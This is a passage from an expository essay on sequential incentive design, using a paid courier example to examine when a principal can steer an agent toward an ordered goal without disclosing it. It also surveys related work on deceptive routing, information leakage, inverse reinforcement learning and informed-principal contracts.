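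On larger maps, a rule about the agent's past can also reveal less of the formula. Suppose B labels every branch of the bank in the city, but the courier's round passes only one. The client can write "if you have been to 12 Mill Lane", and she never learns that other branches would have done as well. He can also add irrelevant conditions, such as an extra cent if she has crossed the bridge, which make it harder to tell which conditions matter. The automaton is one way to write down how payments depend on the past, and he can choose a more confusing one.

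*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, written a year later by three of the five authors, drops the restriction. It lets offers depend on the past to learn the agent's type, not to reach ordered goals. The agent in that paper mostly considers only the next step, so the principal can consult the history privately and show the agent a plain offer for each action. Savas and colleagues used the same approach in 2019 for an agent with a horizon of 1.

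The client might be able to do something similar with a courier who plans three legs. Suppose he gives her the offers for the first two legs openly and tells her that the offer for the third will be in a message on her phone when she gets there. If she has been to the bank, he offers 1.01 euros for Warehouse Lane, and if she hasn't, he offers 1 cent for River Road. She earns 1.01 euros either way, because River Road is already worth 1 euro to her, while the client pays the full amount for Warehouse Lane. Since her third leg from the station is worth the same in both cases, she can plan the first two without knowing what the offer will be or what it depends on.

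This happens because a payment equal to the cost of control leaves her only ε better off than her best unpaid alternative. Even if the courier assumed that the message would offer nothing, she would make the same choices on the first two legs. She doesn't have to know that the payment depends on her past, although it must.

The phone message breaks one of the rules of the 2019 model, in which the agent receives all N offers at the start of its plan. It also requires the client to watch the courier as she rides. But many real principals could send such messages. A delivery app, for example, tracks its riders and can change its offers between jobs. Over many rounds, a courier who kept notes might notice that the offer for Warehouse Lane comes only after a trip to the bank.

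### When the agent has to know the rule in advance

The message works because the client's payments only compensate the courier for what she gives up. Sometimes a principal wants a later payment to influence an earlier action, and then the agent has to know about the payment before acting.

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, study a principal who sees which state the agent reaches but not what it does to get there. He pays according to the state the agent reaches next, and wants to maximise his own rewards minus the payments. They prove that he can sometimes do strictly better when payments depend on history than when they depend only on state and time. Several routes may lead to the same state, and payments based on history let him threaten to withhold later payments from an agent who arrives by the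 wrong route, rather than having to treat all arrivals alike.

Near-optimal payments are also easier to compute when they can depend on history. Finding the best payments based only on state and time is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain fixed percentage of the best. Near-optimal payments based on history can be computed in polynomial time, even though there are vastly more histories than states. Bollini and colleagues compress the history into a single number, which they call a promise: the amount the agent can still expect to gain if it follows the principal's recommendations. At each step, the principal needs only the current state and promise to decide what to offer, and the next state then determines the next promise.

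A promise can reveal the principal's goal even though it states only what the agent is owed, not which events the principal cares about. In this model the principal commits to his whole policy in advance, and the agent plans with that policy in mind. The agent can therefore see which outcomes would raise or lower the promise, and those are clues to what the principal wants. The principal can't avoid this by hiding his threats, because a threat has no effect unless the agent knows about it. The courier's client doesn't need threats because he can see which street she takes and pay for it directly.

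### What it costs to say nothing

Savas and colleagues' argument that the agent must be told the objective also depends on their accepting only the highest possible probability of success. By that standard, a scheme that achieves 0.48 when 0.50 is possible is not a solution. A real client who wanted to keep his errand private could pay for Warehouse Lane on the third leg, tell the courier nothing about the bank, and accept a probability of success two percentage points lower.

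He would also pay slightly more. Warehouse Lane costs him about 1 euro on the third leg of her plan. On the first leg it costs about 1.64 euros, because going to the warehouse means giving up everything she could have earned from River Road over three legs. Ignoring ε, his expected bill is 0.57 euros if his payments don't depend on her past and 0.55 if they do. Most of the difference comes from the times when he pays her for a needless trip to the warehouse.

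One can write the loss in general terms. Suppose the agent may arrive at the same state on the same step with different memory states q. Let p(q) be the probability that it arrives with memory state q, v*(q) the best chance of success from there, and v(q, a) the chance if it takes action a first and the principal steers it perfectly afterwards. Paying for action a in every case costs the principal

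Σ p(q) [v*(q) − v(q, a)]

in probability of success, where the sum runs over the memory states. For Warehouse Lane this is 0.40 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. For River Road it is 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.16. The client chooses the smaller loss. It is small here because there is only a 4% chance that the courier is at the station without having been to the bank, and half of those couriers would have failed anyway.

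With other numbers, hiding the goal can make the client much less likely to achieve it. Suppose he wants her to visit both the bank and the embassy, in either order. The first leg takes her to one of them at random, with equal probability, and the second brings her back to the station. On the third and last leg, she can go to either. If he has to name one of them in advance, it will be the one she hasn't visited only half the time. If he offers to pay for "whichever you haven't visited", he succeeds every time, but she then knows that he wants her to visit both.

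## When the goal can stay undisclosed: certain outcomes and short planning horizons

The client has this problem only when couriers with different pasts can be in the same place at the same time and he wants to send them different ways. If he could always work out from the place and time how much of the errand was done, he could leave the bank out of his offers.

Savas and colleagues make this precise. Take the best scheme the principal could write if he shared the automaton, and the policy the agent follows under it. For each place s and each step t, counted from the start of the errand, let M(s, t) be the set of memory states the agent might be in when it is at s on step t:

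M(s, t) = {q : with positive probability, the agent is at s on step t with memory state q}.

They prove that if M(s, t) never has more than one member, the principal can get the highest possible probability of success with payments that depend only on place, action and time, while keeping his costs as close to the minimum as he likes.

The proof copies payments from the client's full list, which has a separate line for every combination of place, time and memory state. Where only one memory state is possible, he keeps the line for that state, drops its memory condition and deletes the other lines. For example, "On the third leg, from the station, 1.01 euros for Warehouse Lane if you have been to the bank" loses its last clause, because the courier can't be at the station on the third leg without having been to the bank. Where no memory state is possible, because she can't be at that place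 at that time, he can keep any line. She does consider such places when she plans, but each is worth the same to her whichever line he keeps, because each payment makes the chosen action only ε better than her best alternative.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the client wants the courier to cross the bridge next whether or not she has been to the bank, because the warehouse and another branch of the bank are both on the far side. Two memory states are possible at the station, but the same offer works for both. The formula for the loss from silence also gives zero whenever a single action is best in every memory state that might occur.

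### When outcomes are certain

Suppose River Road always takes the courier to the bank. She rides there on the first leg, returns on the second and takes Warehouse Lane on the third. She leaves the station twice, before and after visiting the bank, but the client can tell the two departures apart by their time. He offers a cent for River Road on the first leg and 1.01 euros for Warehouse Lane on the third, without mentioning the order.

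This works for any ordered goal that the agent can achieve, and for any planning horizon. The agent starts from a known place and takes one action in each situation under the scheme, and each action has one outcome, so the agent can follow only one path. That path has one place and one memory state at each step, so M(s, t) can't have two members. Savas and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem. It requires both the agent's policy and the outcomes to be deterministic. If the courier tossed a coin between two equally good routes, couriers with different pasts could again meet at the station.

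For a single target, the client could send the same list of offers for every plan. For an ordered goal, he may have to change the list between plans. If the courier plans two legs at a time, she starts both her first and second plans at the station, and he wants her to take a different street each time. He can still write both lists before she sets out, and he only has to watch where she goes to check which streets he owes her for.

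Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current move. If the environment's state includes the time, the client's payments depend only on the current move, so there is no automaton left to share.

The corollary also relies on the principal being able to predict what the agent will do. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) study a principal who taxes several agents moving at once. Outcomes are certain, and each agent cares first about its own temporal-logic goal and only then about its costs. A static tax is always the same for the same state and combination of actions, while a dynamic tax can depend on what has happened so far. The principal wants his goal to hold in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies from which no agent would gain by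 deviating alone. They prove that dynamic taxes can sometimes achieve this when no static tax can. Unlike the courier's client, this principal can't vary static taxes with time, and can't work out one path in advance because the agents may settle on any of several equilibria.

He would lose some of this advantage if he didn't know her rewards. Different types of courier might respond to the same offers by taking different streets, so there would be several possible paths even though outcomes are certain. He could restore a single path by offering enough to satisfy every type, as in the simple scheme from *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*.

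### When the agent plans only one or two steps

If River Road is unpredictable again but the courier plans one leg at a time, the client can send each offer just before the leg it applies to, as he did with the phone message, without mentioning the bank. This time the model's rules allow it, because a one-leg plan needs only one offer. The errand succeeds with the full probability of 0.50. Savas and colleagues prove that an agent with N = 1 never has to know the goal, however random the environment.

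This case also shows that their theorem's condition isn't necessary. Seen from the start of the errand, two memory states are possible at the station on the third leg, so the condition fails, but the client loses nothing. The result requires the client to write each offer after seeing the path so far. If he had to fix all his offers before the first leg, a short-horizon courier would be no easier to steer than a long-horizon one.

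A horizon of one step isn't required either. Suppose the courier plans two legs at a time. She can't be back at the station from the bank until the third leg, so the client can safely offer a cent for River Road on the first two. Her next set of offers is due on the third leg, and by then he knows which of these cases he is in:

| What the client has seen after two legs | Probability | What he pays for on the next two legs |
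| --- | --- | --- |
| She is at the station and has been to the bank | 0.40 | Warehouse Lane on the third leg |
| She has just reached the bank | 0.08 | Warehouse Lane on the fourth leg, once she is back at the station |
| She is at the station and hasn't been to the bank | 0.04 | River Road on both legs, as at the start |
| She is across the river | 0.48 | Nothing |

The first two cases end in success. The third puts her back where she began, with a 0.50 chance of success. The total probability is 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50, so silence again does not lower the client's chance of success.

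It does affect what he pays, because the price of Warehouse Lane depends on which leg of her plan it is. Ignoring ε, it costs him 1 euro on the second leg of a two-leg plan and 1.20 euros on the first, where she also gives up a 0.2 chance of being turned back and earning another euro on River Road.

| Legs she plans at a time | Best chance of success if he doesn't mention the bank | Expected bill, ignoring ε |
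| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 euros |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 euros |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 euros |

Planning horizons longer than three don't reduce his chances any further. He can pay for River Road on the first two legs and Warehouse Lane on the next two, which gives him a 0.48 chance however far ahead she plans.

A two-step plan is short enough on any map and for any ordered goal of this kind. When the plan begins, the principal knows where the agent is and what it has done. After one step, the automaton updates according to the label of the place the agent has reached, so the place alone determines the new memory state. The agent can't be in the same place with two different memory states until the second step ends, when the plan is already over. Savas and colleagues prove the result only for N = 1, but their counterexample uses N = 3, the shortest horizon at which the difficulty can arise.

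When the agent plans three or more steps ahead, whether the goal can stay undisclosed depends on the map. Suppose the courier has to return from the bank through a yard, so the round trip takes three legs instead of two. If she plans three legs at a time, she gets back just as new offers are due, and the client can again avoid mentioning the bank.

The copying argument can fail if histories that call for different actions lead to the same place before the principal can revise his offers. To check for this, he can take each place and memory state in which a plan might begin and trace where the agent could be, and with what memory, at each of the next N steps. If each place has only one possible memory state at each step, the copying argument works within every plan and a plain list of payments is enough.

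*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* assumes an agent that plans only one step ahead. Savas, Gupta and Topcu call this assumption restrictive, say they chose it mainly to keep the notation manageable, and explain how to adapt their methods to longer horizons. That is reasonable when the goal is only to reach a target, but for an undisclosed ordered goal, extending the agent's horizon from two steps to three can determine whether the best scheme works.

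### Paying an agent to wait

Savas and colleagues also test an ordered goal on their 5 by 5 grid. The agent plans four steps at a time. It earns 2 for moving into the top left cell and 5 for moving into the top right cell, labeled C. Without payments, it takes a route along the top of the grid. The principal wants it to visit A, then B, then C, and payments make it do so with certainty.

The principal pays 2 + 13ε in total. The first payment, 2 + ε, is for moving right from the starting cell, and it matches the reward the agent would otherwise have collected in the top left. The principal pays ε for each of the other twelve steps. On one of them, the third, it pays the agent to move down into the outer wall, which leaves the agent where it is.

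The principal waits one step because the payment needed to induce an action depends on what the agent can reach before its plan ends. From the cell to the left of B, the agent can't reach either reward within four steps, so a payment of ε is enough to steer it. The delay puts the agent in that cell when it makes its second plan.

The courier's client could use the same trick. Suppose she plans two legs at a time, and a delivery worth 5 euros takes two legs from the square, in the wrong direction for the client. If she is at the square when she makes a new plan, the delivery fits into it, and he has to pay her a little over 5 euros to stay on his route. If she reaches the square halfway through a plan, she can't finish the delivery before the plan ends, so a cent is enough. He therefore does much better by paying her another cent to wait for a leg beforehand. She passes up a 5-euro delivery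 for 2 cents, though she accepts each offer willingly. In the model, the client loses nothing from the delay, and the courier can't notice the pattern.

### Slips, missed observations and wrong horizons

Few outcomes are certain in practice. If each step goes wrong one time in fifty, an agent completes a 13-step route without error only about 77% of the time. This is a serious problem for a principal who has written the whole schedule in advance. Suppose the courier has to turn back on River Road on the first leg, when the client was sure she would reach the bank. She may then be at the station on the third leg without having been to the bank, and following his list will take her to the warehouse, where she gets stuck.

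A principal who watches the agent can write a new list of offers when the next plan begins. If the agent plans four steps and slips on the first, the principal has to accept at most three more steps under the old offers, provided the agent doesn't reach a dead end first. The principal can also prepare for slips when he writes the list. The theorem lets him copy any line for places the agent should never reach, but if slips are possible, he should use the line that suits the memory state the agent would most likely have after a slip.

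An agent may also ignore an offer if the gain is too small. A real courier might not change streets for a cent. If she disregards anything under 10 cents, the client has to set ε to at least 10 cents. In the grid example, with amounts in euros, raising ε from 1 cent to 10 would increase the bill from 2.13 to 3.30. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) looks for payments that still work when an agent responds only near-optimally. The problem also arises in the hidden-action model of Bollini and colleagues, where an efficient algorithm first produces payments that make the recommended actions only approximately best for the agent. They add a procedure that makes those actions exactly best, at a negligible loss to the principal.

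The results for short horizons also depend on how often the principal observes the agent. Suppose the courier plans one leg at a time but the client learns where she has been only after every third leg. He has to choose the third offer without knowing whether she has been to the bank, and his best chance falls back to 0.48. The horizon that matters is therefore the number of steps between the moments when he can both learn what has happened and change his offers.

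But he may not need a tracker. He pays only for the streets she takes, so he can use her claims for payment to work out where she has been. If she is at the station on the third leg and has claimed for River Road twice, she had to turn back both times. If she has claimed for it only once, she must have spent the second leg coming back from the bank. This works only if her claims reach him before he sends the next offer. Even the principal in Bollini and colleagues' model, who sees states but not actions, could keep track of an ordered goal, although he couldn't pay for an action directly.

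A mistake about the horizon can lead the client to disclose too little or too much. If he thinks the courier plans two legs when she plans three, he expects to see how the first two turn out before making an offer for the third. But she needs all three offers at the start, so he is back to 0.48 unless he tells her about the bank. If he instead overestimates her horizon, he may tell her about the bank unnecessarily.

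A planning horizon is hard to infer from behaviour because rewards and foresight can explain the same choice. A courier who takes Mill Lane without being paid to may like Mill Lane, or she may be thinking of a good job on the next leg. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies a version of this problem in which several experts share one reward function but look ahead by different amounts. It represents the horizon by a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Simple extensions of an existing method allow solutions that assign several experts the same discount factor, which hides the differences the method is supposed to find. In some settings people reveal their horizons themselves, as in the paper's example of a health app whose users choose between goals for less than a year, for one to two years and for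 longer.

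## What the agent can infer from the payments and its route

The courier knows what each street is worth to her and what the client offers for it, but not what he wants. When outcomes are certain, he never has to tell her, but she can still try to infer it from his offers and a map.

### Following the paid streets

Under Savas and colleagues' scheme, the agent's list has one paid street for every corner on every leg. The agent can therefore trace its route in advance by following the paid street from its own corner to the next, then looking up the paid street there, and so on. For a single target the list repeats, so the agent starts again at the top when it reaches the end. If outcomes are certain, the traced route must pass through the target. On the first 5 by 5 grid, where the agent plans one step at a time, the opening message contains an offer for each of the 25 cells. An agent that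 expected the list to repeat could trace all ten steps to the top right corner of the grid before taking any of them.

The offers don't stop at the target, because the client also offers ε beyond it. But ε is too small to change what the agent does. The last offer above ε therefore marks the last corner where the client had to pay her to do something she wouldn't have done anyway, and the target must lie somewhere beyond it.

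She learns more when the payments stop. If she plans one leg at a time and the first message after she reaches the warehouse offers nothing, the warehouse was the target, unless she has just ridden into a dead end. If she plans four legs at a time, the client's next message may come up to three legs after she arrives, so the target could be any corner she reached during that plan. The client can make the target even harder to identify by offering a cent for her favourite streets for another week.

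### Leaving out the offers she will never use

When outcomes are certain, the client can send a much shorter list, keeping only the offers for the corners and legs on the intended route.

Her behaviour doesn't change. Suppose she has n legs left in her plan. If she stays on the route, she earns nε more than she could have without the client. If she leaves it now, she can earn at most (n − 1)ε more, even if she rejoins on the next leg, because each offer only makes up for what she loses by taking the paid street and adds ε. Savas and colleagues don't discuss shortening the list, but they use essentially this inequality to show that the agent takes the paid actions.

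On the 5 by 5 grid, each message now contains one offer instead of 25, and the agent sees only its next move. These single offers can't reveal more about the principal's objective than the full set of 25, because anyone with the full set could work out the single offers by tracing the route from the start.

The client gives up some protection, because if the courier takes a wrong turn, no offers will bring her back until he sends new ones. He also can't cut nearly as many offers if outcomes are random. When a raised bridge may leave her on either side of the river, he needs offers for both sides, and she can read both. Random outcomes can therefore expose a goal even when the client doesn't have to mention it.

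### Two targets at the end of one street

Suppose Canal Street runs four blocks east from the station to a crossroads. The warehouse is two blocks north of the crossroads, and the embassy is two blocks south. The client wants the courier to go to one of them, and the courier thinks each is equally likely. Outcomes are certain, the cheapest route to either place goes along Canal Street, and the client sends only the offers the courier will use.

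For the first four legs, he makes the same offers whichever place he has in mind. The amounts are the same too, since they depend only on what she gives up. By Bayes' rule,

P(warehouse | offers) = ½ P(offers | warehouse) / [½ P(offers | warehouse) + ½ P(offers | embassy)].

Both conditional probabilities on the right are 1, so her belief stays at one half. Suppose the offer for the fifth leg is for the street going north. That offer has probability 1 if he wants the warehouse and 0 if he wants the embassy, so her belief that he wants the warehouse rises to 1.

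If he sent the full list instead, she would know his objective before she left the station. The list includes an offer for the crossroads, in case she somehow ends up there, and that offer already favors north or south.

The short list keeps the secret until the client has to send the offer for the turn, which depends on how far ahead she plans:

| Legs she plans at a time | When she gets the offer for the fifth leg | Legs she still has to ride before the turn |
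| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | On reaching the crossroads | 0 |
| 2 | On reaching the crossroads | 0 |
| 3 | One block before the crossroads | 1 |
| 4 | On reaching the crossroads | 0 |
| 5 | At the station | 4 |

If the turn comes on leg k, the number of legs of warning she gets is the remainder when k − 1 is divided by N. This is at most N − 1, and it averages (N − 1)/2 if the turn is equally likely to fall on any leg of a plan. A longer horizon therefore gives her more warning on average, but not in every case. Here she gets one leg of warning if she plans three legs ahead and none if she plans four.

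The client can also give her less warning. If she plans five legs at a time, he can pay her to wait at the station for one leg, whichever target he has in mind. She then reaches the crossroads just as her first plan ends, so the turn falls in the second batch of offers. In the 2019 grid example, the principal used a similar delay to save money, but here it also keeps the target hidden from the agent for longer.

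Suppose there is a third possible target, a bank west of the station, and she starts with a belief of one third in each. After the first offer for Canal Street, she can rule out the bank and raise her belief in each of the other two to one half. This inference assumes that the client spends as little as possible, since he could send her to the bank by a longer route. An agent who assumes this about the principal can rule out every target for which the paid route would waste money.

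### What onlookers can tell from a route

Most studies of how much behaviour reveals about a goal involve an actor that chooses its own route while an outsider watches. The actor knows its goal and wants to hide it or, in some cases, make it obvious. The outsider sees no payments. None of these studies tests a paid agent trying to work out what its employer wants, so they bear on the courier only indirectly.

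In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) use the example of robbers heading to one of three banks while the police watch. If the robbers drive straight to their bank, the police can easily infer which one it is. If they first head for another, the police may have very little time left to change their minds. Ornik and Topcu let the actor's reward depend on what the observer believes, so the robbers gain from reaching their bank if the police have guessed wrong and lose if they have guessed right. The actor can then find the best deceptive route by solving an ordinary planning problem in which the observer's belief is part of the state. To do this, the actor has to know, or at least have a model of, how the observer forms beliefs.

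Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, supply such a model. Their observer expects the actor to head for its goal fairly efficiently but not perfectly. Among the behaviours that fit this expectation, the model uses the most random one, which is why it goes by the name of maximum entropy. For an actor that started at s₁ and is now at s, the observer's belief in goal G is approximately proportional to

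P(G) exp[V_G(s) − V_G(s₁)],

where P(G) is the belief at the start and V_G(s) is, roughly, minus the cost of getting from s to G. The observer asks how much closer to each goal the actor has come. How it got there makes no difference.

An onlooker of this kind watching the courier on Canal Street would also keep his belief in the warehouse at one half until she reached the crossroads, since every block up to there brings her equally close to the warehouse and the embassy. Suppose he gives each leg a weight of one. When she is one block north of the crossroads, she is one leg from the warehouse and three from the embassy, and his belief in the warehouse is about 0.88. If he expected her to wander more, and so gave each leg a weight of one half, it would be about 0.73. The courier was already certain of the warehouse before she turned, because she had read the offer.

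Savas, Verginis and Topcu tested their deceptive routes on people. In the first study, 320 people recruited online each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one route across a 9 by 9 grid with obstacles, and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. Routes from their method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as routes from an earlier method that improves a path by small adjustments. Routes that followed a simple rule, going to the false goal first, also misled people significantly more often than the shortest route or the earlier method's routes.

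The second study had 240 people and four possible goals. The simple rule sent the actor towards the false goal nearest the true one, which on this map produced the shortest route. This rule misled people significantly less than the new method did. The new method had no significant advantage over the small-adjustments method on people's first guesses, but it did when the researchers also counted second guesses.

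These results suggest that people can infer a goal from a direct route fairly well, and that the courier's client keeps his goal somewhat hidden from onlookers without paying extra, because he buys the cheapest route rather than the shortest. A bystander who expected an efficient route would find the agent's detour on the first 5 by 5 grid odd, but the agent would not, since it knows its own rewards and can see why the detour was cheap.

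Deliberate misdirection takes time. In a simulation on the streets of Manhattan, Savas, Verginis and Topcu required the actor to have at least a 0.8 probability of reaching its goal within a time limit. With a 40-minute limit, the actor first pretended to head for a decoy, but with a 30-minute limit it took a shortest route.

### Putting a number on the leak

Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications*, measure secrecy by the entropy of the observer's beliefs,

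H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the observer gives to task i. Entropy is highest when every task seems equally likely. It is 1 bit for two equally likely tasks, 2 bits for four, and zero when the observer is certain. On Canal Street, the courier's uncertainty is 1 bit until she gets the offer for the fifth leg, and then it is zero. If the bank is also possible, it starts at 1.58 bits, and the very first offer removes 0.58 of them.

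In one example, an actor has to deliver supplies to a blue base. The observer considers every task that the actor's policy completes with a probability of at least 0.8, and weights each in proportion to that probability. The actor's best policy is to visit the yellow, green and red bases as well, which leaves the observer with 1.999 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 2.

That near-perfect score mainly shows that the actor had time to carry out both tasks. When each of the two is completed with a probability between 0.8 and 1, the entropy can't fall below 0.99 bits. The observer's rule also ignores timing. The actor is due at the blue base at steps 9 and 10 and at the red base only at steps 29 and 30, and a human observer might well suspect that the first stop was the one that mattered. Hibbard and colleagues note that one could give the observer a different rule, although the computation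 may then need different methods.

The courier's client could copy this approach by paying her to visit the warehouse and then the embassy, regardless of which one he cares about. If every leg costs him 1 euro, he pays 10 euros instead of 6, and her belief about which one he cares about stays at one half. He must keep paying until she has visited both, since stopping at the warehouse would reveal that it was his objective.

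### Learning from repeated errands

A client who hires the same courier every day gives her more evidence from which to infer his objective. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and a follower estimates it from the leader's past actions. The leader in these games wants the follower to estimate the strategy accurately. The paper defines the inferability gap as the difference between what the leader would earn if the follower knew the strategy and what it earns when the follower estimates it.

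The main example is a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian prefers to wait if the car stops more than half the time and to cross otherwise. If the car proceeds, it earns 2 when the pedestrian waits, but loses 8 when the pedestrian crosses because it has to make an emergency stop. A car that stops slightly more than half the time would earn about 1 per encounter if the pedestrian knew this. But a pedestrian who has seen the car only once will cross next time if it drove on and wait if it stopped, so the car's expected return in the second encounter is about −1.5. A car that always stops gets the same return after the first encounter as it would if the pedestrian knew its policy, but it earns nothing.

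Karabag and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of encounters, and that it is smaller when the leader's strategy is less random. They also tested 24 people in a driving simulator. Each person met two types of car 15 times and estimated how often each type would stop. For most types, the average estimate approached the true figure. People learned quickly when the car stopped 10% or 90% of the time, and their estimates varied more when the true figure was closer to 50%.

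A client who wants to hide his objective can reverse this advice and choose the courier's destination at random. If he always sends her to the warehouse, her estimate of how often he does so is right after one errand. If he tosses a coin each day between the warehouse and the embassy, her estimate will typically still be off by about 10 percentage points after 25 errands. Even if she knew exactly how often he sends her to each place, she still wouldn't know what he gains from it.

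### From a route to a purpose

A courier who has worked out that she is going to the warehouse may still not know the client's whole goal. She passes five corners on Canal Street on the way. The client may only want her at the warehouse, or he may also want her to pass the third corner first, where someone is watching for her. He could require any combination of the five corners, or none, which gives 32 possible goals. The cheapest route to the warehouse passes all five corners, so every one of these goals leads to the same offers and the same ride.

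Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out an actor's rewards from its behaviour, runs into the same difficulty. In the extreme case, an actor whose rewards are the same everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so that explanation fits whatever it does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much stays open when the observer has much better evidence. Their actor takes better actions more often but tries every action sometimes, and the observer knows exactly how often it takes each action in each state. Write π(a | s) for that frequency, c for how random the actor is, and δ for how much it discounts the next step. Then for any numbers v(s) whatsoever, one for each state, the reward

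c log π(a | s) + v(s) − δ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The numbers v(s) shift reward between the present and the future. An actor may go to the warehouse because arriving there is worth a lot, or because each step along the way is worth a little, and its choices can be identical in both cases.

A grid with 25 cells and four moves in each has 100 unknown rewards. The observed move frequencies give only 75 independent numbers, because the four frequencies in each cell must add up to one. That leaves 25 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each cell, however long the observer watches.

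Observing behavior under more varied conditions helps identify the rewards behind it when more observation under the same conditions doesn't. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by seeing behavior under the same rewards with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that holds exactly when the observations are enough to recover the rewards. It also shows when an observer who can't recover them can still use the observations to train an agent that does well in a new environment.

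For the courier, a closed street could be such a change of environment. If roadworks block the third corner and the client cancels the job, he probably needed her at that corner, whereas paying her to reach the warehouse another way would suggest that he didn't.

She already knows her own rewards, and the choices she has to interpret are the client's offers. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues similarly have a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the environments he had in mind, and it stays uncertain about anything not found in them. If he never thought about lava, his leaving it out of the reward function is no evidence that he wouldn't mind the robot driving through it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*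 (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended the idea to many other kinds of human behaviour, including corrections and demonstrations.

The courier could reason about the client's list in the same way, asking which goals would make these offers sensible. But unlike the robot's designer, the client doesn't want to be understood, and if he expects the courier to study his offers, he can choose them with that in mind.

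## Making the same offer whatever the goal

A principal who fits his offers to his goal risks revealing it, which economists call the informed-principal problem. Most contract theory assumes that the principal has no private information, so he can predict how the agent would respond to each contract and pick the one that suits him best. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) explain in *Neo-Optimum* that this method fails when the principal has private information, because the agent's response depends on beliefs that the offer itself can change. In their example, a buyer may pay more for a product with a warranty, partly to have the warranty and partly because she takes it as a sign of quality.

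Myerson's solution is the principle of inscrutability. For any equilibrium in which principals with different private information make different offers, there is another with the same results in which they all make the same offer. (In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by acting differently, and everyone's beliefs fit how the others act.) The client offered the bridge bonus every day to hide when he expected the van. He can avoid paying for needless crossings if the common offer leaves him a choice to make later.

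### Putting the choice inside the contract

Suppose the client wants the courier at the bridge on half of all days and at the warehouse on the other half. Going to the bridge costs her 2 euros in lost earnings and effort, and going to the warehouse costs her 4. If he makes a separate offer each day, he pays 2 euros for the bridge or 4 for the warehouse (ignoring ε), and she knows his goal as soon as she reads the offer. He can copy this arrangement with a single contract:

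1. He writes both offers into it: "I will name either the bridge, for 2 euros, or the warehouse, for 4 euros."
2. He offers this contract every day. It is the same whatever he wants, so when she reads it she still thinks the two goals equally likely.
3. She accepts, because she would have accepted either offer on its own.
4. He then names the place he would have asked for anyway. He has no reason to name the other one, since he could have offered that in the first place and chose not to.
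5. She now believes what she would have believed after the separate offer, so she does what she would have done then.
6. If he ever offers some other contract instead, she reacts as she would have in the original equilibrium, where such an offer gained him nothing.

*How Informed Do You Want Your Principal to Be?* (Deb, Pai and Roesler, 2023) describes a version in which the principal reports his information privately and the contract itself determines the outcome. The agent then has less information than in the original equilibrium, and so has no new way to gain by acting differently.

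The copying argument shows that the old results are still possible under the common contract, but the contract may have other equilibria too. A closely related result, the revelation principle, lets a designer replace any scheme with one in which people report what they know. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that this replacement is safe in every environment only if the designer assumes that people will play her favourite equilibrium, which a nervous courier might not do.

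### What she knows when she signs and when she rides

Under the common contract, the courier learns the client's goal only after she accepts, when he names a place and before she rides anywhere. This doesn't harm him as long as the payment covers her costs at each place.

Now suppose he offers 3 euros for whichever place he names. Her average cost is also 3 euros, so she is willing to sign. But when he names the warehouse, the job costs her 4 euros and pays only 3, so she will leave if she is free to. He can hold her to the contract by taking a deposit of more than 1 euro, which she forfeits if she leaves. An agent who signs without knowing the goal may therefore have to act once she knows it, and the contract works only if something other than the payment keeps her from leaving.

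The goal can stay hidden while the agent acts only if her instructions don't reveal it. On Canal Street, the instructions for the first four legs don't reveal it, because the ride is the same whether the goal is the warehouse or the embassy. After that, one goal requires a turn north and the other a turn south, and a contract can't hide that difference.

Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, study a principal who cannot enforce agreements. She can only choose a device that collects private reports from all the players and sends each of them a private recommendation. The players can ignore their recommendations, so each recommendation must be worth following given what it reveals. The principal must also be willing to use the device once she knows her own information. Koessler and Skreta prove that this adds exactly one requirement. Whatever her information,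 she must do at least as well as in some equilibrium without communication, given some belief the others might hold about her. The others can always ignore an unexpected device, so she can't count on doing better than that by switching to one. The plan that looked best on average before she learned her information can fail this test.

*The Informed Principal with Agent Moral Hazard* (Clark, 2021) considers an agent whose action the contract can't directly control. The principal can propose contracts that leave some of her own later actions open. A client who leaves the place blank in the contract similarly lets himself choose it later.

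### When refusal changes the game

The copying argument also assumes that refusing is worth the same to the agent whatever she believes about the principal. This holds for the courier, who can go back to her ordinary round, but may not hold for someone who will meet the principal in court.

Suppose the client and the courier are in a legal dispute, and the client's case is equally likely to be strong or weak. A trial is worth 40 euros to the courier if she doesn't know which. If it is common knowledge that his case is weak, a trial is worth 50 to her. If it is common knowledge that his case is strong, a trial is worth 10, because he fights harder when he knows that she expects to lose. The average of the two is 30. Suppose too that a client with a weak case would propose a settlement worth 50 to her, that a client with a strong case would propose one worth 10, and that neither would rather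 propose the other's. She accepts either settlement, because she can infer from the proposal what a trial would bring. If he instead puts both settlements into a single contract, it is worth 30 to her on average. But she then learns nothing about his case before deciding, so a trial is worth 40 to her and she refuses the contract.

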